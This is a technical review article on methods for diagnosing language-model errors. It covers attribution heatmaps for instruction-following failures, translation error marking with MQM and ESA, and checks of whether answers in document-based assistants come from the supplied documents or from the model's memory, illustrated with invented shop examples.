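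The heatmap alone revealed a cause in most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. A large share of the mathematics errors remained unexplained even with the graph. Tan and colleagues show the exact shares only in a chart, but an appendix covers 57 usable cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, and the heatmap explained 34 of them. The reported percentages imply about 145 usable cases on these benchmarks, so the 57 may not be typical.

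Underweighting relevant tokens was the most common pattern on every benchmark. Of 20 IFEval cases from the smallest model, 14 showed only underweighting, one showed only overweighting, and five showed both. These counts depend on people's readings of heatmaps. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 38.9% of 18 IFEval cases, compared with about 33% expected from choosing at random among three labels. After the discussion, they agreed on 83.3% of 24 coding cases, but agreement after the discussion was reported only for coding.

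### Removing the words behind an error

To check the scores, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures from the four benchmarks and masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. AttnLRP worked in all 60 cases and required masking 1.7 tokens on average. CP-LRP also worked in every case, with an average of 2.0 tokens, while a simple gradient method needed 3.7 and failed in two cases. The small gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP suggests that the choice between them mattered little for these failures.

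The test shows that the top tokens affected the model's choice, but it is weak evidence that masking them fixes the error. The model only had to stop choosing the wrong token, and its new first choice could also have been wrong. Masking can also remove something the user needs. Masking "Shakespearean" in the itinerary prompt might remove both the comma and the style the user asked for. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word, and the natural remedy is to make that word more prominent rather than mask others.

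Tan and colleagues didn't test whether people who use heatmaps write better prompts, and related evidence is discouraging. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, AI agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted how prompt edits would change its behaviour no better than agents that only read the transcript. Heatmaps from relevance propagation are a different kind of tool and might do better, but the study shows why they should be compared with just reading the prompt and reply.

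### Larger models and later stages of training

Researchers can also use attribution to compare models on the same error. Tan and colleagues ran the smallest model's IFEval failures through versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the same token pairs. The larger models favoured the correct token in most cases. In the smallest model, the words of the instruction (such as the ban on commas) had an average score of zero or above, so they did nothing to favour the correct token. In the larger models, the average was clearly negative, so the instruction did favour it. Where the larger models still made the error, the scores looked almost the same at every size.

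Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. The argument is partly circular, because the scores are shares of the logit difference, so some of them must fall when it does. The location of the change is more informative, since the change could have come from other words while the instruction stayed irrelevant. The comparison also favors the larger models because it includes only cases that the smallest model got wrong.

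In a second comparison, Tan and colleagues studied saved versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open seven-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training. They collected its IFEval failures after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and examined the same token pairs in 12 later versions. The preference for the wrong tokens declined steadily. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the task description and the answer so far came to push the model much less toward the errors. Training on pairs of better and worse answers moved the scores further in the same direction. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, changed them less.

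A developer with the saved versions could use such comparisons to see whether training is changing how the model responds to instructions or only its output. The study's results may not apply to the much larger models behind most commercial assistants.

### The error has to come first

Much of the diagnosis took place before anyone calculated an attribution. Tan and colleagues gave each answer that the benchmarks had marked as a failure to four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking), along with the task and, for some tasks, the correct solution. Every token in the answer was numbered, and each model had to identify the first wrong one and explain in fewer than 50 words why it was wrong. The instructions for GAIA2 also described typical errors, such as calling the wrong tool or writing to a folder before checking that it exists. When at least two of the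 four models agreed, human annotators checked the result.

Even this step was somewhat uncertain. At least two models chose exactly the same token in 56.0% of the mathematics failures, 57.4% of the coding failures and 74.3% of the IFEval failures. If tokens up to three positions apart count as the same, agreement rises to 86–90%. Under that looser rule, human annotators approved 86.4% to 97.3% of the agreed choices. A shift of three tokens can matter a lot for attribution, because each position has its own logits and heatmap.

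The explanations from the four models are already close to failure-type descriptions. Anyone who identifies the comma as the wrong token in the itinerary knows which rule it breaks and where. Attribution can add a possible reason, but it can't find the error, because it would produce a heatmap for a correct answer too. An overseer with thousands of unchecked replies therefore needs another way to decide which ones to examine.

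*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a partial exception. The method builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, summarises the graph's structure as a list of numbers, and trains a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct. The classifier could flag an error that nobody has noticed, but it has to learn from steps that someone has already marked as correct or incorrect.

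Tan and colleagues accept that studying outputs is an effective way to find and sort failures, but they want attribution to separate errors that look alike and have different causes. A comma in the itinerary could result from too little weight on the ban, a strong influence from the Shakespearean style or a habit from training. The label "broke the no-commas rule" covers all three, but the shop in the kettle example would need to make the rule more prominent in the first case, change the style instruction in the second and use a different model in the third.

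This is a good argument for looking at causes after finding an error, though the two patterns aren't purely causal labels. To say that a model gave a relevant word too little weight, an annotator has to know which words should have mattered, and that depends on the task's rules as well as the model. Tan and colleagues also tried to group 23 failures automatically by the structure of their attribution graphs. Grouping them by how relevance built up across the layers gave completely different results from grouping by where the relevance came from, and neither produced clear types of failure.

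Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the software for the study, is openly available and runs on local copies of open models, so outsiders can repeat the method. It doesn't include the study's prompts, traces or other data, so anyone who wants to dispute a choice of token or the reading of a heatmap has to recreate the cases first.

### Errors that pass through written reasoning

Tan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning for every benchmark except GAIA2 because reasoning makes the first wrong token harder to find. When they turned it on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 kept the same labels, four got different token pairs and one output never ended. They also say their method is limited for errors that accumulate over several steps, which may have no single token to explain.

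Attribution is also harder when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose the shop's assistant first writes, "The 60-day period applies," and then answers "Yes". An attribution of "Yes" may give most of the credit to the assistant's own sentence, without showing what led to that sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with a method called CAGE. CAGE scores the influence of all earlier text on each generated sentence, changes negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. It then passes the credit for each generated sentence back to the text that influenced it, until all the credit reaches the prompt.

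In the invented example below, the direct influence columns show the rescaled scores. The assistant's own sentence receives 0.60 of the direct credit for "Yes".

| Source | Direct influence on the assistant's sentence | Direct influence on "Yes" | Total influence on "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund clause | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Exchange clause | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Customer's message | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
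| Assistant's sentence | – | 0.60 | – |

The total for the exchange clause is 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.47. Counting only the prompt's direct influence would make the clause look unimportant, although the assistant's reasoning relied on it.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into math word problems and measured how many of the necessary sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons with methods that count only direct influence. For one method that replaces whole sentences, the score on the larger Llama model rose from 0.262 to 0.437, where 1 is perfect. This test assumes that the model relied on the necessary sentences, which may not be true when its answer is wrong.

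Deletion tests avoid that assumption because they measure changes in the model's output. In these tests, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, although some differences were tiny. The average improvement was 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on the other two sets of tasks.

CAGE would be a poor tool for the comma example, however, because it discards negative scores, and Tan and colleagues diagnosed that error from the missing negative score for "commas". Walker and Ewetz discarded negative scores because scores otherwise became unstable, growing very large or cancelling one another as they passed through the graph. Their method can show which text supported a wrong conclusion, but not which instruction should have prevented it.

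*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to reasoning text. It estimates how the parts of the text affect one another from the model's output probabilities, without access to its internals. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of parts, and the scores were more faithful than those of other methods on five datasets and four reasoning models. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea to models that answer questions about images. It follows both direct and indirect influence, so it can also trace an error to part of an image.

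## Finding translation errors with attribution and with error categories

Tan and colleagues had to find the first wrong token before they could use attribution. In machine translation, researchers have tried to use attribution itself to find the errors. They can measure how well this works because translators and linguists have marked the wrong words in thousands of machine translations.

### Attribution of a quality score

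The method uses one model to translate a sentence and another, a quality estimation model, to predict how highly a person would rate the translation. The quality estimation model is given the source sentence and the translation, but no correct version. If a mistranslated word lowers the predicted rating, attributing the rating to individual words should rank that word near the top. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) tested this in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*.

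In one example, an Estonian sentence means "Evald cannot believe that Pille is so attached to her." The translation had "You" instead of "Evald" and "Pilate" instead of "Pille". Both wrong words and the two names in the source sentence got high scores.

These scores explain the quality estimation model. They suggest that "Pilate" affected its rating, but they don't show why the translation model wrote that word. To find that out, an overseer would have to run attribution on the translation model, for instance by comparing "Pilate" with "Pille" as Tan and colleagues compared the comma with "and".

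Fomicheva and colleagues used translations from Romanian, Estonian and Nepali into English that professional translators had corrected. A program had labelled as bad every word the translators changed. The quality estimation model learned only from ratings of whole sentences. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad word scores higher than a randomly chosen good word from the same sentence, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for sentences that people had rated below 70 out of 100.

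| Method | Romanian | Estonian | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Attention weights | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Translation model's own probabilities | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Model trained on labelled words | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient as the input changes step by step from a blank baseline to the real text. Attention weights measure how much the model uses each token. With integrated gradients, the top-scoring word was bad in 84% of the Romanian sentences and 91% of the Nepali ones, but about two thirds of all the words in the Nepali translations were bad.

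The third method treats a word as suspect if the translation model gave it a low probability. It uses no second model and did about as well as attribution, so an overseer who can get these probabilities may gain little from attribution here. A model trained on labelled words did better than either method, but such labels are expensive to collect.

### Why scoring the input tokens failed

The two attribution methods in the table scored hidden states inside the quality estimation model. Fomicheva and colleagues also tried LIME, which removes words from the input at random and fits a simple formula to how the rating changes. LIME was close to chance on all sentences with at least one bad word, with an AUC of 0.51 for Romanian, 0.55 for Estonian and 0.52 for Nepali. Integrated gradients reached 0.73, 0.64 and 0.66 on the same sentences.

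Their explanation is that nobody can recognise a translation error from the word alone. "Pilate" is a real name, and is wrong only because the source has "Pille". At the input, a token's representation contains its identity and position. In later layers it also contains information about the surrounding words and the source sentence. Integrated gradients worked best at layers 9 to 11 in all three language pairs.

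Deletion has another weakness in this task. Removing "Pilate" leaves a sentence that still doesn't mention Pille, so the rating may hardly improve. The kettle example didn't have this problem, because removing the exchange clause left a usable prompt.

Scoring hidden layers has drawbacks, though. By layer 10, the hidden state at "Pilate" also reflects other words, so its score is no longer strictly a score for that word. The overseer also needs access to the model's internals and some labelled sentences to choose the layer.

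### The Eval4NLP contest

Labels taken from corrections can exaggerate the number of errors. One Romanian sentence means "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians." The machine translation was "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal." Because the translator had rearranged the sentence, the program labelled every word as bad, including "Serbian troops".

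In *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021), Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore asked people to highlight the errors directly. All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted the date. A word counted as an error if most annotators highlighted it.

Six teams submitted systems that rated each translation and scored its words. The organisers added three baselines. The first gave every word a random score. The second applied SHAP to XMoverScore, which measures how closely a translation matches its source in meaning, and the third applied LIME to TransQuest, a quality estimation model. The table shows AUC for words in the translation.

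| Method | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP baseline | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| LIME baseline | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Attention weights | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Word matches inside the metric | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Training on artificial word labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

SHAP's poor result may be partly due to XMoverScore, whose ratings agreed only weakly with human ratings for Russian–German and German–Chinese. Weak ratings don't explain why LIME located errors poorly on Romanian, where its AUC was only 0.63 even though TransQuest's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings.

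The team in the fourth row used the same kind of metrics as the SHAP baseline but read how well each word matched the other sentence directly from the metric. This was more useful than SHAP in three of the four language pairs. The team in the last row created its labels by comparing machine translations with human ones, so it did not rely on attribution alone.

Human marks also can't show whether an attribution is faithful. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation*, distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect how a metric reached its score, from plausible ones, which match human judgement. They imagine a metric that gives a faulty German sentence 0.8 because its first two words have eight letters. The faithful explanation would cite the letter count, which would seem absurd to a person. An explanation that cited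 the mistranslated verb would be plausible but false. In both 2021 tests, a low AUC could therefore mean that the attribution was wrong or that the quality estimation model was relying on something other than the errors.

Neither test required the methods to recognise a correct translation. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras left out sentences without bad words, and the Eval4NLP organisers left out those with perfect ratings. In sentences with high predicted ratings, the top attribution scores tended to go to common words, so an overseer would first have to use the rating to choose which sentences to inspect. WMT26, a machine translation conference on 28 and 29 October 2026, includes a new contest in which systems have to decide whether a passage contains any errors.

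### Marking the type and severity of an error

Professional evaluators of translations more often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A trained annotator marks the faulty words, chooses a category such as mistranslation, terminology or punctuation, and rates the error as minor or major. A minor error usually counts for 1 point and a major error for 5. This gives a failure-type description of each error and a point total for the passage.

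In the sentence about the Serbian troops, an annotator might label "Austria" a mistranslation, because the source refers to the retreating Austrians. The annotator could also label "in withdrawal" a mistranslation, because it makes the Serbian troops seem to be the ones leaving. If both errors are major, the penalty is 10. A second annotator might label "in withdrawal" a minor error of awkward style, which lowers the penalty to 6. Both annotators have found the same fault, but they would give the developer of the translation system different diagnoses.

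Such disagreements are common. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level and 1 for perfect agreement. In 2014, Arle Lommel and colleagues reported average kappas of 0.25 to 0.34 for fine-grained MQM labels. The Eval4NLP annotators, who only had to highlight wrong words, reached 0.45 to 0.67 for words in the translation. This comparison is only rough because the data were different.

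Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, asked MQM annotators to mark the same English–German translations again two months later. Only 29.3% of their error marks overlapped with one from the other round, 18.9% also had the same category, and 11.6% had the same category and severity. This suggests that much of the disagreement is over which text to mark as an error. Annotators usually didn't mark the same place twice, but when they did, they picked the same category about two thirds of the time. Labels for agent traces have similar agreement problems.

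Kocmi and colleagues propose a simpler scheme called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark the faulty words and their severity, without assigning categories, and then rate the whole passage from 0 to 100. The final rating avoids a flaw in MQM, which sums the marked errors and so can count one mistake twice. For example, one system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The correct verb also needs a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two places, and MQM's formula would penalize both.

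ESA took a typical annotator 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM, and didn't require MQM training. When Kocmi and colleagues ranked translation systems with each scheme, each ranking agreed with an earlier MQM campaign on 94.9% of system pairs. But annotators using ESA missed more individual errors. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, ESA annotators marked 56% of these planted errors, while MQM annotators marked 76%.

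An overseer can choose the better system without error categories, but needs them to know whether most errors involve terminology or punctuation. Someone could add the categories later by classifying the marked errors. Kocmi and colleagues accept the lack of categories in ESA because they designed it to compare systems rather than diagnose them.

### Words that aren't there

If a translation leaves out a phrase, the remaining words may all be correct, which leaves nothing in the translation to highlight. The Eval4NLP annotators dealt with this by highlighting the untranslated words in the source. That doesn't always work. Russian has no articles, for example, so when an English translation lacks a necessary "the", the source has no word to highlight either.

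Attribution can also score source words, but a high score doesn't show whether they were mistranslated or omitted. In the Estonian example, "Pille" scored highly because of a mistranslation, but an omitted name might have scored just as highly. The SHAP baseline in Eval4NLP was close to chance on source words, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54.

Annotation schemes can include omission as a type of error. ESA has a "missing" tag, which one annotator used when a German translation dropped the speaker's label from a transcript. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained an open Google model to list translation errors with their category and severity. For an omission, the model copies the missing words from the source. When the faulty text appears more than once, the model adds neighbouring words to show which instance is wrong, such as which of four commas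 in a sentence. In one set of English–German annotations, 21% of the marked passages appeared more than once.

The main contest for such systems, the error-marking task at the WMT conference, didn't count omissions or error categories in 2025, and the 2026 task again covers only errors located in the translation. The results below are therefore weak evidence of how well language models notice missing text.

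### Language models as annotators

By 2025, language models that mark errors themselves had replaced attribution as the leading way to find translation errors without a human reader. Every team in WMT25's error-marking task used one. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared the systems' marks with those of human annotators, character by character, in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the system's marks that are correct) with recall (the share of the errors that it found), and gave half credit for marks with the wrong severity.

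The best system, Juraska and colleagues' model, had an average F1 of 13.5% over 16 language pairs. A second human annotator averaged 47.5% on the 14 pairs that had one. Scores varied widely by language pair. On English–Japanese, the second human scored only 12.0% and the best main entry 10.1%, so the human annotators hardly agreed with one another either. On English–Maasai, the human score was 93.4%, probably because annotators often marked whole passages as wrong.

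The ranking also depended on how Lavie and colleagues averaged the results. When every passage counted equally, a different system led with 30.3%, the human figure rose to 71.6%, and Juraska and colleagues' model fell below both baselines.

Newer language models did much better in a test reported in *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026). Three professional linguists each marked errors in 600 English–Russian translations. Popov and colleagues used two of the linguists as standards and compared the third linguist and various language models with each of those two. The annotation scheme had five levels of severity and separated errors of meaning from other errors.

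| Annotator | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Three models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% |

The combination used Claude Opus 4.6 to merge its own marks with those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It cost about $1,720 per 10,000 passages, compared with roughly $48,920 for one linguist. These scores aren't comparable with those from WMT25, because a mark could count as matching a linguist's even if the two only partly overlapped. They also measure only whether the models located the errors, not whether they chose the right category. The third linguist was still better at deciding which of two translations had the lower MQM penalty, with 75.3% correct against 69.3% for the combined models.

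The examples in the prompt strongly affected the results. GPT-5.2's F1 was 39.3% without any complete sample annotations, 37.0% with samples from WMT25's annotators, and 44.8% with two samples on which several linguists had agreed. An overseer who wants a model to label errors may therefore get better labels from a few carefully checked examples than from many hasty ones.

Precision was much lower when Popov and colleagues tried the combined models on WMT25 data. On English–Italian, the models found 70.1% of the errors that people had marked, but only 10.5% of the models' marks matched a human one. A second human annotator had a precision of 20.3%. Popov and colleagues think sparse human annotations are probably one reason for the low precision. In their Russian data, which support this, the conference's annotators had found only 12.3% of the errors that the linguists marked. Some of the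 models' unmatched marks may be real errors that people missed, but an overseer would still have to check them all.

Missed translation errors can also distort tests of other models. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models' accuracy on English test questions and their translations. Translation errors were associated with lower accuracy, even after controlling for faults in the English originals and for whether the model answered the English version correctly. An overseer who tests an assistant with translated questions might therefore blame it for the translator's mistakes.

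People can start from an earlier set of error marks. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had annotators review and edit MQM marks that came from themselves, another person or an automatic system. The second pass produced better annotations, mostly because the annotators found errors that the first pass had missed. This is encouraging because reviewers could have checked only the marked words. However, these annotators were judging translations. Professional translators who see highlighted errors also have to correct them, often under time pressure, and may read the unmarked text less carefully.

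## A false statement in an answer based on documents

Many assistants work from several documents, whereas a translation has to match one source text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the user's question, and the language model writes an answer from them. An overseer can compare the answer with the documents, but the model may have confused two of them or added something it learned in training. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI still added unsupported content when they summarised a document, with hallucination rates from 6.5% to 19.2%.

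### One answer, five claims

In another invented example, a customer asks the shop's assistant about a kettle, the K2. The search program returns two product sheets. The K2 sheet lists a 1.7-litre capacity, 3,000 watts of power, a two-year warranty and a body of stainless steel, "which resists rust". The other sheet describes an older kettle, the K1, which has a three-year warranty. The assistant's answer makes five claims, including that the K2 has a three-year warranty.

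Context attribution scores how much each passage of the supplied documents influenced a chosen part of the answer. In the table below, a sheet's score for a claim is the claim's log probability with both sheets in the prompt minus its log probability without that sheet. A factual check splits the answer into claims and labels each one as supported by, contradicted by or absent from the sources.

| Claim | Score of K2 sheet | Score of K1 sheet | Factual check | True? |
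|---|---|---|---|---|
| The K2 holds 1.7 litres. | +2.6 | +0.2 | Supported | Yes |
| It has a three-year warranty. | −0.7 | +3.1 | Contradicted | No |
| It uses 3,000 watts. | +2.9 | +0.1 | Supported | No |
| Stainless steel resists rust. | +0.1 | 0.0 | Supported | Yes |
| Vinegar removes limescale. | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not found | Yes |

The K1 sheet made the warranty claim about 22 times as probable, but it doesn't support the claim, because it describes a different kettle. The factual check gives the overseer enough reason to withdraw the claim. The attribution suggests that the overseer could prevent similar errors by changing the search so that questions about the K2 no longer return the K1 sheet.

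The wattage is wrong because the K2 sheet contains a misprint; the kettle uses 2,200 watts. Neither explanation reveals the error, since the check shows that the answer matches the sheet and the attribution points to the right sheet. The assistant will keep repeating the error until somebody compares the sheet with the kettle and corrects the document.

Even without the documents, the model would have written that stainless steel resists rust. The K2 sheet supports this claim but hardly influenced it. The advice about vinegar also came from the model's memory, and no document supports it. The advice is true, so whether to withdraw it depends on the shop's rules. A shop that allows only documented claims could add a care guide to its documents.

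*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) divides false answers into two types. In a faithfulness violation, the model misuses the supplied text. ("Faithfulness" has a different meaning when applied to explanations.) In a factuality violation, the error comes from the model's internal knowledge. The misprint fits neither type, so it is safer to check separately whether a claim matches its sources and whether it is true.

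### Finding the passage behind a word

Deleting whole documents is too coarse when each one contains many facts. ContextCite, a method from 2024, fits a formula to the effects of random deletions, as LIME does, but it deletes sentences instead of words. It gives each sentence a score, but a sentence can also contain several facts. TokenShapley, the method from Xiao and colleagues, scores single tokens. It also takes less computation than Shapley estimates usually do, because it doesn't run the language model on altered prompts.

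Xiao and colleagues store every token of the documents with a numerical summary of the text just before it. To explain "three" in the warranty claim, they summarise the answer up to that word and find the document tokens whose summaries are most similar. These neighbours vote on the next word. A document token's Shapley value is its average contribution to the vote for "three". In the experiments, only the nearest neighbour's vote counted, so a token got credit mainly for being the same word after similar text.

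The Shapley values therefore explain the vote rather than the language model's choice. For the warranty, the method would probably find the "three" on the K1 sheet, which is the right place. It might also trace the claim about rust to the K2 sheet, although the model didn't need the sheet to write it.

In two of the tests, people had marked the passage that supported each key phrase of an answer, and the method had to find that passage. Xiao and colleagues compared TokenShapley with a method that matches the model's internal states for words in the answer and the documents. They ran the matching method themselves on three models with six to eight billion parameters and also quoted its published results for two of them.

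| Test | TokenShapley | Other method, rerun | Other method, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum (1,319 examples) | 91–93% | 76–84% | 89–90% |
| Verifiability-Granular (197 examples) | 82–85% | 62–71% | 78% |

The paper's main reported gain of 11–23% matches the gaps on the smaller test, measured against the rerun. Compared with the published results, TokenShapley gained about two percentage points on QuoteSum and seven on the other test. On 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pages, TokenShapley's top five sentences matched the marked answers about as well as ContextCite's did, with F1 scores of 0.417 and 0.412. It also found every value in lists of random pairs, which an ordinary text search can also do.

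In a fifth, more direct test of influence, Xiao and colleagues removed the top-scoring sentences from news articles and measured how far the log probability of the model's summary fell. With a Llama model, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 random removals. With a Mistral model, it fell by 1.33 and 1.48. ContextCite has an advantage here because its formula is fitted to this kind of change. Still, based on these results, TokenShapley seems suited to finding a passage to check a number against, and a deletion method to finding out what the model relied on.

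### Documents or memory

A citation usually suggests that the cited passage produced the claim as well as supporting it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether answers came from the documents by changing facts in them. For example, they might change the year of an event from 1985 to 2011 throughout the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. An answer of 2011 came from the documents, and an answer of 1985 came from the model's memory. They discarded answers that gave neither year or both.

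They ran the test on 800 questions with each of six open models. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The share rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% in the largest, and was highest in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had citations, about the same share as for other claims.

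These rates depend on the test's setup. With the largest Qwen model, 8.5% of claims came from memory when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Models presumably rely on memory more often when a date looks absurd. The measured rates were roughly twice as high in an earlier version of the test, because it left the titles unchanged and models could still read the original year there.

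An overseer can run the same test on one suspect claim just by editing the documents and sending prompts. The shop could change the K1's warranty to six years and repeat the customer's question. If the assistant's answer now gives the K2 a six-year warranty, the claim came from the K1 sheet.

Deletion is less reliable for this purpose. Removing a passage takes away its evidence for every possible answer, and the model may still produce the same value from another passage or from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured how well attribution methods separated memory claims from the rest, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite reached 0.51 on the one model they tested it on, and removing one passage at a time reached 0.54 to 0.67 across all six models. The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79.

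Even these methods mostly detect whether the model could have given the answer without the passage. One Qwen model could do so for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. At most 45% of the claims that Abbas and colleagues' detector flagged came from memory, and they conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to act on.

They also tried a common type of support checker, a small model that estimates whether a passage implies a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims from memory. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the claim passes the check. This is convincing for ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain this result. The altered passages contradicted the claims from memory, so a good checker should have flagged those claims. For one Qwen model, the checker gave them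 a higher average support score (0.33) than the claims that came from the passages (0.21), so it seems to have missed the changed dates.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, describe the same difficulty with documents in a model's training data, since the model can reproduce their content without using the copy in the prompt. They look for traces of this by comparing the model's internal states with and without the document, but their method can't confirm the source of an individual answer. *CiteEval* (2025) has a judge sort sentences by origin, and the judge may assign a sentence to the model's own knowledge only if the context neither contains nor implies it. That rule would assign the claim about rust to the K2 sheet even if the model had drawn on its own knowledge, so the labels record whether the context supports a sentence rather than where it came from.

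In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included both the changed value and the original, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. An overseer could use these warnings to list documents to check. Such a warning might have exposed the misprint on the K2 sheet, but only if the model had learned the correct wattage in training.

### Signals of error inside the model

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) had earlier looked for signs of false answers in a model's attention. In *Attention Satisfies*, they treated a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in" has one constraint, the player's name. A request for films by a certain director that won a certain award has two. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which answered more than 40,000 prompts from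 memory, without documents.

When an answer was wrong, the model had usually attended less to the tokens that stated the constraint. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a simple classifier, SAT Probe, to predict errors from this attention. It did about as well as the model's own probability for its answer, though often slightly worse, and combining the two usually worked best. For the two smaller models, SAT Probe could predict most failures just as well halfway through the computation.

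SAT Probe also gives a separate prediction for each constraint. An overseer could learn that a suggested film probably has the right director but not the award, which is close to a failure-type description. But somebody has to mark the constraint tokens first. Attention was higher for famous names, so part of the signal may reflect how often a name appeared in the training data. The pattern resembles the underweighting of relevant words that Tan and colleagues saw in heatmaps, but here it is a statistical tendency and may not explain a particular error.

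Brink and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, to predict whether an answer came from the context or from memory. To make the training examples, they took passages from Wikipedia and tested which names each model could supply without the passage. They removed those names from the passage, so that a correct completion had to come from memory. They left in the names the model couldn't supply, so that a correct completion had to come from the context.

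The best probes reached F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.96 on three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some of the probes' success but not most of it. The probe's F1 was 0.77 to 0.81 on a different set of prompts, in which a false statement contradicted the model's memory. These prompts are closer to what a real document assistant handles, since it can usually draw on both the documents and its memory. Each model also needs its own probe.

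Brink and colleagues then checked how errors related to the source a model used for its answer. For facts that a model could recall, they supplied an irrelevant paragraph. The risk of a wrong answer was up to about 70% higher when the probe indicated that the model had relied on that paragraph. For facts that the model couldn't recall, they supplied the right paragraph, and relying on memory raised the risk by about 30%. These increases are relative, so if 20% of answers from the right source were wrong, a 70% increase would bring the error rate to 34%, and most answers from the wrong source would still be correct.

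Many answers, including the K2's wattage, were also wrong even though they came from the right source. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check an answer or search for better documents, but not enough reason to withdraw a claim. Brink and colleagues introduce their work with the example of Air Canada, which was liable for its chatbot's false statement about refunds on bereavement fares. They suggest that knowing the answer's source would have let the airline verify it against its policy. The airline could have compared the two without knowing the source. Knowing it would have been more useful for preventing a repeat.

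### How accurately checkers label claims

The largest recent comparison of automatic checkers uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%, and the best published result in November 2026 was 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report the same figure for their system, which combines three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree.

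Two of those models, used alone, accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 66% of the unsupported ones. If the shop's assistant made 1,000 claims and 50 were unsupported, a checker with those rates would catch 33 of the 50, miss 17, and also flag about 105 supported claims. Withdrawing every flagged claim would remove about three supported claims for each unsupported one, so the shop would do better to have someone read the flagged claims first.

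The checkers often missed a single wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped, in a long summary that was otherwise correct. Of 57 unsupported claims about news articles, one model caught 21, and the combined system, which examines the parts of a claim separately, caught 33. But the combined system's strictness also led it to reject supported claims from Wikipedia, of which it accepted only 71%. AI agents read a sample of its errors on the Wikipedia claims and judged that it had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or objected to trivial missing details, but nobody checked their reading. On answers to questions from specialists, the leading systems all scored only about 60%.

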